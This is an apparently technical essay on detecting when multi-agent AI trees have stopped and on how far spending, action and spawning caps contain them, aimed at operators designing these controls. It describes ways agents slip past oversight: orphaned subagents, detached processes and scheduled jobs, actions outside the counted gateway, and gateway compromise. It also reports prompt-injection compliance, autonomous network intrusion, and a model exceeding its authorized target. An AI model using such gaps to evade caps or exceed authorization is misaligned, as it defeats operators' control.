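Suppose a subtree holds $20 of the budget and has spent $12 when all its agents look idle. The software gives the remaining $8 to another subtree, and then a late message restarts one of the idle agents. If that agent still has its old allowance, both subtrees can spend the same $8. The overspending is at most the allowance returned too early. The same bound applies when a lease expires while its holder is still running.

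A central counter avoids this, because the software can lower the first subtree's budget before raising the second's. The restarted agent's next request would then fail its budget check. The software only has to reserve money for requests still in flight. Termination detection therefore matters most when agents or sites hold their own allowances, as with a bounded counter, and the software needs to return what they haven't spent.

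Even with a central counter, an operator needs termination detection to confirm that a stop order has worked. An exhausted budget doesn't confirm this, because an agent with no money left can still change files or run commands.

### Dijkstra and Scholten: every message needs an acknowledgement

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem for computations that start at one machine and spread through messages, as an agent tree spreads from its root. Every message must eventually receive an acknowledgement. Starting a subagent counts as sending it a message. Each agent then follows four rules:

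1. It counts the messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet.
2. If a message arrives when the agent owes no acknowledgements, the sender becomes its caller. The agent doesn't acknowledge this message yet.
3. It acknowledges any other message immediately.
4. When it is idle and its count is zero, it acknowledges its caller's message.

The tree has stopped when the root is idle and its count of unacknowledged messages is zero. The table tracks this count for a root, R, and each of four subagents.

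| Step | Event | R | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R starts A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A starts C and D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C finishes and acknowledges A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B sends C a question and becomes idle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | D finishes and acknowledges A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | A finishes and acknowledges R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | The question reaches C, which restarts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
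| 8 | C answers and acknowledges B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | B finishes and acknowledges R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between steps 6 and 7, all five agents are idle (R is only waiting), but B's question is still on its way. R's count is 1, so R doesn't declare the tree finished. In step 8, C can send its answer and its acknowledgement as one message, as long as B reads the answer before acknowledging R.

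The method is correct because all unfinished work traces back to the root. While an agent is working, it hasn't acknowledged its caller, so the caller's count is above zero. The caller therefore can't have acknowledged its own caller, and the same holds at every level up to the root. A message in transit also keeps its sender's count above zero. These chains can't loop, because an agent gets a new caller only when it isn't the caller of any other agent. So if the root is idle and its count is zero, no agent is working and no message is in transit.

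The root's count also always reaches zero at some point after the work ends, because the agents at the ends of the chains can then acknowledge their callers. Each acknowledgement lowers the number outstanding, and no new messages raise it.

An agent needs only a count of the agents it has messaged, not a list of them. The method also works when messages between agents form a cycle.

For budgets, though, an agent in the middle of the tree can send an acknowledgement and its subagents can still start spending again. A acknowledges R in step 6, but C, which A started, then restarts to answer B. If R had already reassigned the unused allowance of A and its subagents, C might spend money that now belonged to another agent. Before recovering a subtree's allowance early, the software must either block messages from outside the subtree or charge the work to the agent that requested it. Such messages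 can occur in Claude Code. Anthropic says that a subagent with the messaging tool starts with a list of the other named agents in the session.

### Credit that must all come back

Bosilca and colleagues also describe a method that Mattern and Huang proposed independently. Mattern's 1989 paper is titled *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery*, and Huang's version is known as weight throwing.

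The root starts with a credit of 1, and every message carries part of its sender's credit. The receiver adds that part to its own credit. An agent that becomes idle returns all its credit directly to the root. When the root is idle and its credit is back to 1, the whole tree has stopped.

Here are the same nine steps with credit instead of acknowledgements. Each sender passes on half of its credit, except in step 8, where C sends all of it because it has no more work to do.

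| Step | R | A | B | C | D | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R starts A, then B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. A starts C, then D | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3. C finishes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 4. B sends C a question and becomes idle | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 5. D finishes | 3/4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 6. A finishes | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
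| 7. The question reaches C | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. C sends B the answer | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. B finishes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credit in every row adds up to 1. Each working agent and each message in transit holds some credit, so the root can't have all of it until no working agents or messages in transit remain. After step 6, the missing eighth is in B's question.

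Repeated halving soon produces very small fractions. An agent that starts with 1/2 and sends 59 messages in a row has 2⁻⁶⁰ left. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 2⁻⁶⁰ rounds to exactly 1, so the root could declare the tree finished while that agent was still working. Mattern avoids this by using only powers of two and storing the exponent, in this case 60.

Bosilca and colleagues use whole numbers instead. In their simulations, each process starts with 2³² units of credit, and one that runs low can borrow more from a controller, which tracks how much it has issued. A process with no credit must wait for a loan before sending anything. In an agent tree, an agent without credit would also have to wait before starting a subagent.

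When tasks were assigned to processes in rotation, Four Counters needed about a third as many control messages as this credit method for 47 tasks, but three and a half times as many for 202,007 tasks. The credit method therefore has no clear advantage in a tree with a few dozen agents.

### Why a spending budget can't replace credit

A spending budget also starts at the root and gets divided among subagents, but agents use it up. If the root hands out $20 and gets $7 back, agents may have spent the other $13, or a working agent may still have some of it.

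The root can tell the difference if every agent reports its spending when it returns its unspent money. Once the returned money and reported spending add up to $20, no agent has any money left to spend. Zhu and Wang's protocol accounts for every unit of the budget in the same way.

But an agent without money may still be working, for example by running a script that costs nothing, and a message that carries no money could restart an idle agent. With credit, the software must not let an agent work or send a message unless the agent holds some. A tree that divides its budget in this way therefore needs separate credit or acknowledgements to show that it has stopped.

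### The lower bound on control messages

Chandy and Misra proved in *How Processes Learn* (1986) that any termination detection algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least as many control messages as the computation itself sends. Dijkstra and Scholten's method sends exactly one acknowledgement per message, so no algorithm can send fewer control messages in the worst case.

Each message of the computation can force the processes to send another control message to detect termination. After the work has ended, some process has to send a control message without first receiving one, or no process would find out. But that process can't always tell whether another process is still working, so it sometimes has to send the control message too early. The other process can then wake it with a new message, after which it may have to send another control message too early.

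Many computations need fewer control messages. When a single task moves from process to process, Bosilca and colleagues' method uses at most two control messages per process on average, no matter how often the task moves, because each process sends all its credit along with the task.

In the worst case, a tree of 156 agents needs 155 acknowledgements for starting its 155 subagents, plus one for each later message between agents. As with checks at a central counter, the delay is negligible compared with the time a model request takes.

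### Stopping a tree that is still growing

A stop order can miss an agent for the same reason that a check can:

1. The software lists the root's subagents, A and B.
2. A starts C.
3. The software stops A and B.

C is now an orphan, an agent that keeps running after its parent has gone. At OpenClaw's default limits, C would be on the second of five levels and could have up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active descendants. Listing the agents again would catch C but might miss subagents C had started in the meantime.

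The repair is to prevent new spawns before making the list:

1. Withdraw the right to spawn from the whole tree.
2. List all the agents, order them to stop, and reject any message that would restart one.
3. Wait until every agent has confirmed that it has stopped and no request or message is still in transit.

The list is complete only if the software checks the right to spawn and records the new subagent in one indivisible step. Otherwise, A's spawn could pass the check just before the withdrawal, and C could enter the records just after the software made the list, so the list would omit C. The same race occurs when two agents read the same remaining budget.

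If the agents run on several machines, the software can't withdraw the right to spawn everywhere at once, but the stop order can travel down the tree. The software running each agent first blocks that agent from spawning, which makes its list of children final, and then sends the order to all of them. It confirms to the parent only after the agent has stopped and all the children have confirmed. The order must also reach each child after the message that starts that child, or the child could start after the order has passed.

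In a tree with three levels of subagents, an order to stop takes three messages down and three up along each branch, plus the time agents need to finish or abandon their current step. A payment or database write that an agent has already sent may still take effect.

### Cascading stops in OpenClaw

When a user stops a parent agent, OpenClaw also cancels the subagents below it, according to its *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. In Swarm mode, which runs larger groups of subagents, this includes those still waiting in a queue. The documentation doesn't specify whether OpenClaw stops running agents from spawning subagents before it selects which ones to cancel, so it is unclear whether a subagent started during the selection could avoid being canceled.

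OpenClaw's /stop command reports how many subagents stopped and how many failed to stop, and OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. Resetting a conversation also fails if OpenClaw can't cancel all the subagents. If a spawn fails partway and OpenClaw can't confirm that the new subagent has stopped, that subagent keeps its slot. This may waste a slot, but it prevents another subagent from taking the place of one that is still running.

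OpenClaw relies on a timeout for some other subagents. If a run has no recorded end and OpenClaw can't verify that anything is still executing it, the run stops counting towards the limits after two hours, or later if it has a longer time limit. If the run were still going, its parent could exceed its limit on active children.

In OpenClaw, subagents keep running if their parent finishes normally or times out. One of the commands that other programs can use to abort a chat also leaves them running unless it names a specific run. Restarting OpenClaw may not end them either, because it can resume unfinished subagents afterwards unless they were explicitly stopped.

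### Background subagents in Claude Code

Claude Code runs subagents in the background by default. The main agent immediately receives a notice that a subagent has started, and the subagent's report arrives in a later turn. The main agent can therefore be idle while its subagents are still working, so a program that treats the end of the main agent's turn as the end of the job may close the budget too early.

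Anthropic's list of what Claude Code does at a spending cap follows the same order as the repair above, starting with blocking new subagents. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude Code waits for confirmation from every subagent before it ends the query.

Anthropic also lets developers run a script whenever a subagent starts or stops, which they could use to count the subagents still running. A count of zero doesn't mean the whole tree has stopped, because the main agent may be about to start another subagent. The count also leaves out separate background sessions, which aren't subagents of the session.

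The user interface also has to distinguish an order to stop from confirmation that the work has stopped. In Slack, where companies can build agents into their chat, clicking the stop button doesn't change the session's status. The agent's software has to clean up, tell the user that the work has stopped, and then update the status itself.

### When an agent crashes

If C crashes after step 7 in the example, B never receives C's acknowledgement, so R's count stays at 1. With the credit method, R's credit stays at 7/8. Neither method declares the tree finished too early, but both wait forever, and any allowance that depends on the answer stays locked.

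Treating a crashed agent as if it had acknowledged its caller can be worse than waiting. If A crashes after step 2 and the software removes A's message from R's count, the count can reach zero while C and D are still working.

Lai and Wu's version of Dijkstra and Scholten's method instead makes the root the new caller of the crashed agent's children. According to Matocha and Camp, the root might still declare termination before a delayed message from one of the children arrives. The method must also make sure that agents have received every message the crashed agent sent, and replace the root if it crashes. After a crash, every surviving agent has to contact the root, so the root can become a bottleneck. Tseng's version of the credit method takes a snapshot of the whole system after each crash.

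*A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) adapts an algorithm that takes a different approach. In Safra's original, a small message called a token travels around a ring of all the processes and waits at each one until that process is idle. The token carries a running total of messages sent minus messages received. Processes also mark receipts that could have made the total wrong, as in the Four Counters example. If the total is zero and no such mark remains, the computation has ended.

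A crash can destroy the token, and the counts of messages sent and received may never match once a process has crashed. Fokkink and colleagues keep a separate count for each process, so that the others can discard the counts for a crashed one. The process before the crashed one in the ring sends a replacement token. Each crash adds only one message, and the method works even if several processes crash at once, but the token grows with the number of processes.

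Such algorithms are easy to get wrong. When Fokkink and colleagues used software to explore the possible sequences of events, they found a subtle bug in the version they had published earlier.

All these repairs require a perfect failure detector, which eventually notices every crash and never mistakes a working process for a crashed one. Fokkink and colleagues point out that such a detector is possible if messages have a known maximum delay. On a single machine, the operating system can report that a process has ended. Across a network with no known maximum delay, a timeout can't distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one, and leases have the same problem.

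Termination is even harder to detect when agents can recover from a crash. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal show in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* that detection is impossible if processes may crash and later recover. A weaker version of the problem, in which the algorithm may make a finite number of mistakes, can be solved under certain conditions. But each mistake could release an allowance that a recovered agent then uses.

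This applies to agent programs that resume subagents after a restart, as OpenClaw does. An operator can avoid the problem by permanently barring a crashed agent from resuming before treating it as stopped. The money reserved for the agent's last model request must also stay reserved, as it does after a lost reply.

### Scheduled jobs and detached processes

Termination detection covers only agents and messages that the software counts. When an agent schedules a job for midnight, it in effect sends a message that will arrive later, and no agent waits for an acknowledgement. If every agent finishes by six in the evening, the root's count is zero and all its credit has returned, but the job will still run at midnight. If the job starts a new agent session, that session may also get a new budget.

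The software could include scheduled jobs by giving each one some credit, which would return to the root only after the job had run or somebody had cancelled it. The root would then not declare a tree with a daily job finished until somebody cancelled the job, which is correct but may be inconvenient. A simpler option is to stop subagents from scheduling anything. An example configuration in an earlier guide, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, denies them the scheduling tool, cron. That works only if they can't schedule jobs another way, such as with a shell command.

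Detached processes, which keep running after the agent that started them has finished, cause a similar problem. In OpenClaw, stopping a parent also ends ordinary commands that its subagents have left running, but not commands that an agent deliberately started as independent background work. An operator could therefore be told that every subagent has stopped while a script is still changing a database.

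Nous Research chose the opposite rule for its Hermes Agent. Background processes belong to the agent that started them, and closing a subagent ends all its remaining processes, including those from earlier turns. A server that has to keep running after the subagent closes must start in the parent's session. The rule makes it easier to stop a subtree completely, but a subagent running a long build has to wait for it to finish before reporting, because closing the subagent would end the build.

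Hermes can end only processes that it has recorded. On Linux, an operator can also put the whole tree in a control group, which includes detached processes on the same machine, and check that the group is empty. This check doesn't detect jobs on other machines or an email that will restart an agent when somebody replies.

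## How far spending, action and spawning caps contain autonomy

Caps limit quantities that software can count, such as dollars, tool calls or subagents, but operators usually set them to prevent harm that is harder to count, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong supplier. A cap contains an agent tree only to the extent that the harm depends on the quantity the cap limits.

### Overshoot that nobody can undo

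For model costs, the number of dollars spent is nearly the same as the harm done. If a session with a $5 cap ends at $8, the operator has lost $3 and can lower the next job's cap to make up for it.

Extra actions can be much worse than extra spending. Suppose the outage-response agent and 20 subagents share a limit of 20 writes to live systems, and the software checks the count before each write but raises it only afterwards. When the count is 19, all 21 agents could pass the check, for a total of 40 writes. If one of the 20 extra writes deleted a customer's records, lowering the next day's limit wouldn't restore them.

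Raising the counter before each write starts would prevent this overshoot. But an exact cap still allows 20 writes, and the first of them could delete the records. If a cap admits N actions and one action can do at most h in harm, then

total harm ≤ N·h.

The cap sets N but does not change h. The bound is useful for model requests, where h is the price of the longest permitted request. But if an agent can delete a production database, h is the value of the database, and lowering N from 100 to 20 does little to protect it.

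### Permission before the action, or a check afterwards

To reduce h, a person or program has to judge each action before it happens. Operators should therefore require permission for every action they can't undo. They can check ordinary spending afterwards, as long as they can afford the largest possible overshoot.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes an authorization system that includes such permissions. The system scores each action from 0 to 1 on irreversibility, on how much it could affect and on the sensitivity of the data, then takes a weighted sum. An action that scores above a threshold needs an approval token. Each token works once, and only for that action with the same parameters in the same session, so two subagents can't both act on one approval.

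A weighted sum can let some irreversible actions through without approval. For scoring resources, Muruaga's default weights are 0.4 for the number of people and systems affected, 0.4 for irreversibility and 0.2 for sensitivity. If an operator used the same weights for approvals, permanently deleting one person's unimportant notes might score

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46.

With a threshold of 0.5, the deletion would go ahead. An operator who wants to approve every irreversible action should make irreversibility alone enough to require approval.

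Approvals also take time. Muruaga suggests setting the threshold so that less than 15 percent of actions need approval. If each of 156 agents makes a tool call every ten seconds, 15 percent is about 140 approvals a minute, far more than a person could read. Requiring approval works only when irreversible actions are rare. One way to keep them rare is for subagents to prepare their changes separately and for the root to submit them together for one decision.

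Some actions are also easy to make reversible. If the software holds outgoing emails for ten minutes and its count lags by one minute, it still has time to cancel any emails over the limit. Backups make file deletions reversible, provided that the agents can't delete the backups too.

### What $168 of model use achieved

A small budget may not keep an agent harmless, even though a serious attack takes a lot of work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured the cost of one such attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls. The network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a route and compromise it without human help.

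Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was smaller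 than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

Other conditions made it harder. The models had no internet access, and AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on their abilities.

A $5 cap would have stopped every run, because the cheapest cost about $50. A $168 cap would have stopped only about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. If the operator allowed a new session with the same cap every day, and each session had a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 75 percent after two days and 87.5 percent after three.

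Better metering would hardly help, because the median run cost only about 18 cents a minute, compared with more than $800 a minute for the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill. An alert for unusually fast spending would probably miss the median run, and a ten-minute metering lag would add less than $2 to its total. A $200 cap could therefore work almost perfectly and still leave enough money for the attack.

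Many harmful actions cost very little. An agent that already has permission to delete a database can do it with one tool call, for a few cents of model use. Muruaga tested the authorization system on InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents. About 60 percent of the set's 510 direct-harm cases still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough.

### A fixed cap buys more as models improve

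The median cost of compromising the network fell by a factor of about 2.6 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than three months apart. A $200 cap would have covered less than half the cost of a median run with GPT-6 Astra, but all of it with GPT-6.2 Astra, with $32 left over.

The change from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, is harder to express as a ratio because that model never succeeded. AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or tokens. An operator who had tested only that model could easily have concluded that a budget of a few hundred dollars was safe.

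A higher success rate lowers the cost per success even if prices stay the same. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of its easy challenges and 17 percent of its hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 and 39 percent. If attempts with both models cost the same, the average cost per success fell by a factor of 4.5 on the easy challenges and 2.3 on the hard ones.

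An operator can also switch to a cheaper model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 at advertised prices. A $100 budget would therefore pay for 8 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and 357 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving applies only to tasks the cheaper model can do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack.

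A dollar cap allows more work when prices fall or a model needs fewer tokens, so operators should review it whenever the model or its price changes. Lowering the cap need not reduce useful work, because ordinary tasks often become cheaper too. Price cuts don't affect a token cap, but it still allows more work when a model needs fewer tokens for the same task.

### Spending, actions and spawns outside the count

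The bounds on overshoot in the earlier cases all assume that everything the cap is meant to limit passes through the counter. If a tree spends $5 through a gateway and $500 elsewhere, the gateway's $5 cap has held, but the operator has still spent $505.

A spending cap can miss what agents spend through another account, such as a colleague's or another project's. An action cap can miss actions taken through services that the gateway doesn't control, including free ones that never appear on a bill. Agents can also recruit other agents by message. If another company's agent acts on such a message, it uses that company's budget, and its subagents count toward that company's limits, if it has any.

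Model developers already look for some of this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents, including how the model engages with messages from outside agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions involving real websites, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far.

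In Muruaga's design, every tool call goes through one gateway, which rejects any call whose authority it can't verify. An agent can't get around a rejection by rewording its request. But this works only if the services behind the gateway accept no calls from anywhere else. The safest arrangement is for the gateway, not the agents, to hold the passwords and keys, and for the network to block other connections.

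Where that is impractical, the operator can count writes at the database itself, including writes from forgotten agents and outside scripts. But each protected service then needs its own limit, and no single limit measures the tree's total activity.

The counter must also be out of the agents' reach. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't compromise the gateway or the system that makes its decisions. The Zero Energy results weaken that assumption, since two models broke into a network that security experts had reviewed. AISI didn't test a budget gateway, and a small program with few functions should be easier to defend than a company network. Even so, an operator of highly capable agents shouldn't run the counter on a machine where those agents can execute commands.

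### The six ceilings in Bounded Agents

Muruaga's system gives each session six ceilings, which the agents can't change:

| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Levels of delegation |
| Cumulative blast radius | Total potential damage, using a score for each resource |
| Irreversible effects | Actions that can't be undone |
| Sensitivity class | How confidential the data may be |
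| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions across different domains |
| Compute cost | Spending on computation |

A ceiling on total blast-radius scores reflects harm more closely than a spending cap alone. In Muruaga's example, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database scores 0.88. With a ceiling of 1, an agent could change seven calendar entries, but one action on the database would leave only 0.12, too little to change a calendar entry.

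None of the six directly limits how many subagents a tree can start.

The formal definitions follow a single chain of delegation, from the user to an agent, then to its subagent, and so on. Each agent's ceilings are no higher than its parent's, and it inherits its parent's usage so far. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach therefore never grows from one level to the next. This holds on every branch, so no subagent can reach a resource that the root could not.

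Limiting each chain doesn't limit the total across branches, because siblings aren't on each other's chains. Suppose the root may make two irreversible transfers and starts five subagents before making any. Each subagent inherits a count of zero, so it may also make two. If each keeps its own count, together they can make ten transfers while every chain still satisfies the definitions.

By default, Muruaga lowers the blast-radius ceiling by 30 percent at each level. With five children per agent, this doesn't stop the combined allowance from growing:

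| Level below the root | Agents | Ceiling for each | Ceilings added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.70 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.49 | 12.25 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.343 | About 42.9 |

If each agent has five children and gives each one 70 percent of its own ceiling, the combined allowance grows by a factor of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 at each level. To keep it from growing, a parent with c children would have to give each at most 1/c of its own ceiling, or 20 percent with five children. A subagent with a ceiling of 0.2 couldn't even edit a shared document, which scores 0.40.

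The gateway could instead charge each action to the agent and all its ancestors, as Agent libOS does. Muruaga's system already keeps one history of actions for the whole session and could keep the totals there. According to the paper, the gateway updates consumption in an indivisible step before each action. This would prevent a race if all the branches used the same total, but the paper doesn't say whether they do.

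Muruaga does address concurrency for forbidden combinations of actions. For example, a policy might forbid a session from both reading confidential files and sending external email. If one subagent asks to read a confidential file while another asks to send an external email, and the gateway checks both requests against a history that includes neither, both pass. The proof therefore requires the gateway to process these checks one at a time. This should cause little delay, since 99 percent of full checks took at most 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop, excluding network delays. Muruaga didn't measure performance under parallel load.

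The system did well against several kinds of attack. In 609 test cases, Muruaga inserted a harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one to simulate an attacker controlling the model. Attempts to steal data succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the system, depending on the type of task and attack, and never succeeded with it. The system cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent.

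These results provide little evidence about the six ceilings, because most blocks came from rules about which actions may be combined and which actions fit the user's task. Muruaga tested the ceilings mainly in constructed scenarios, such as an agent trying to make three transfers when the limit was two. The delegation tests covered chains of two to eight steps, and none of the reported tests had many branches acting at once.

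Stricter control also prevented some legitimate work. In a separate test, the agents' task completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower when Muruaga simulated human approvals, and 13.9 points lower when the system refused every action that needed approval.

### Caps as protection against any intention

The case for caps as a safety measure is that they don't depend on what an agent is trying to do. An enforced cap stops an overspending agent's next request whether the cause is a bug, a misunderstood instruction or an attacker's message.

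Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers tried to make 13 leading models follow malicious instructions hidden in material the models were reading. Every model complied in some attempts, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. If a tree started 4,000 subagents and each met one such attack, about 20 would comply even at the lowest rate.

Models also differ greatly in how often they exceed their authorization. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This difference matters for interpreting the Zero Energy results, which show what a model can do when directed to attack, not how often it would start an attack by itself. An operator can't be sure that one test predicts behaviour in a different job, but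 a cap doesn't require that prediction.

The opposing view is that caps control costs and give false assurance when people treat them as containment. An operator who sees that a tree can spend only $200 may give it broader permissions or skip approvals. The tree could then do serious damage well within its budget, and the operator would find no breached limit in the record.

This objection is right about harm that a single action can cause, but much weaker for harm that builds up through repetition, such as runaway bills, thousands of unwanted emails or a database overloaded by retries. A cap directly limits this kind of damage, and retry loops were the largest group in Khan's catalogue. It is unknown how often operators relax other controls because they have a cap, but one precaution is to choose an agent's permissions as if it had no spending cap.

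A cap can also limit how long a tree works before a person reviews it. At the median rate in the Zero Energy test, about $11 an hour, a $50 cap would pause the agent after roughly four and a half hours. If a supervising program raises the cap automatically, the tree can continue without that review. A person deciding whether to raise the cap needs to see what the agents have done as well as the bill, because the bill would show the same $50 for breaking into a network as for market research.
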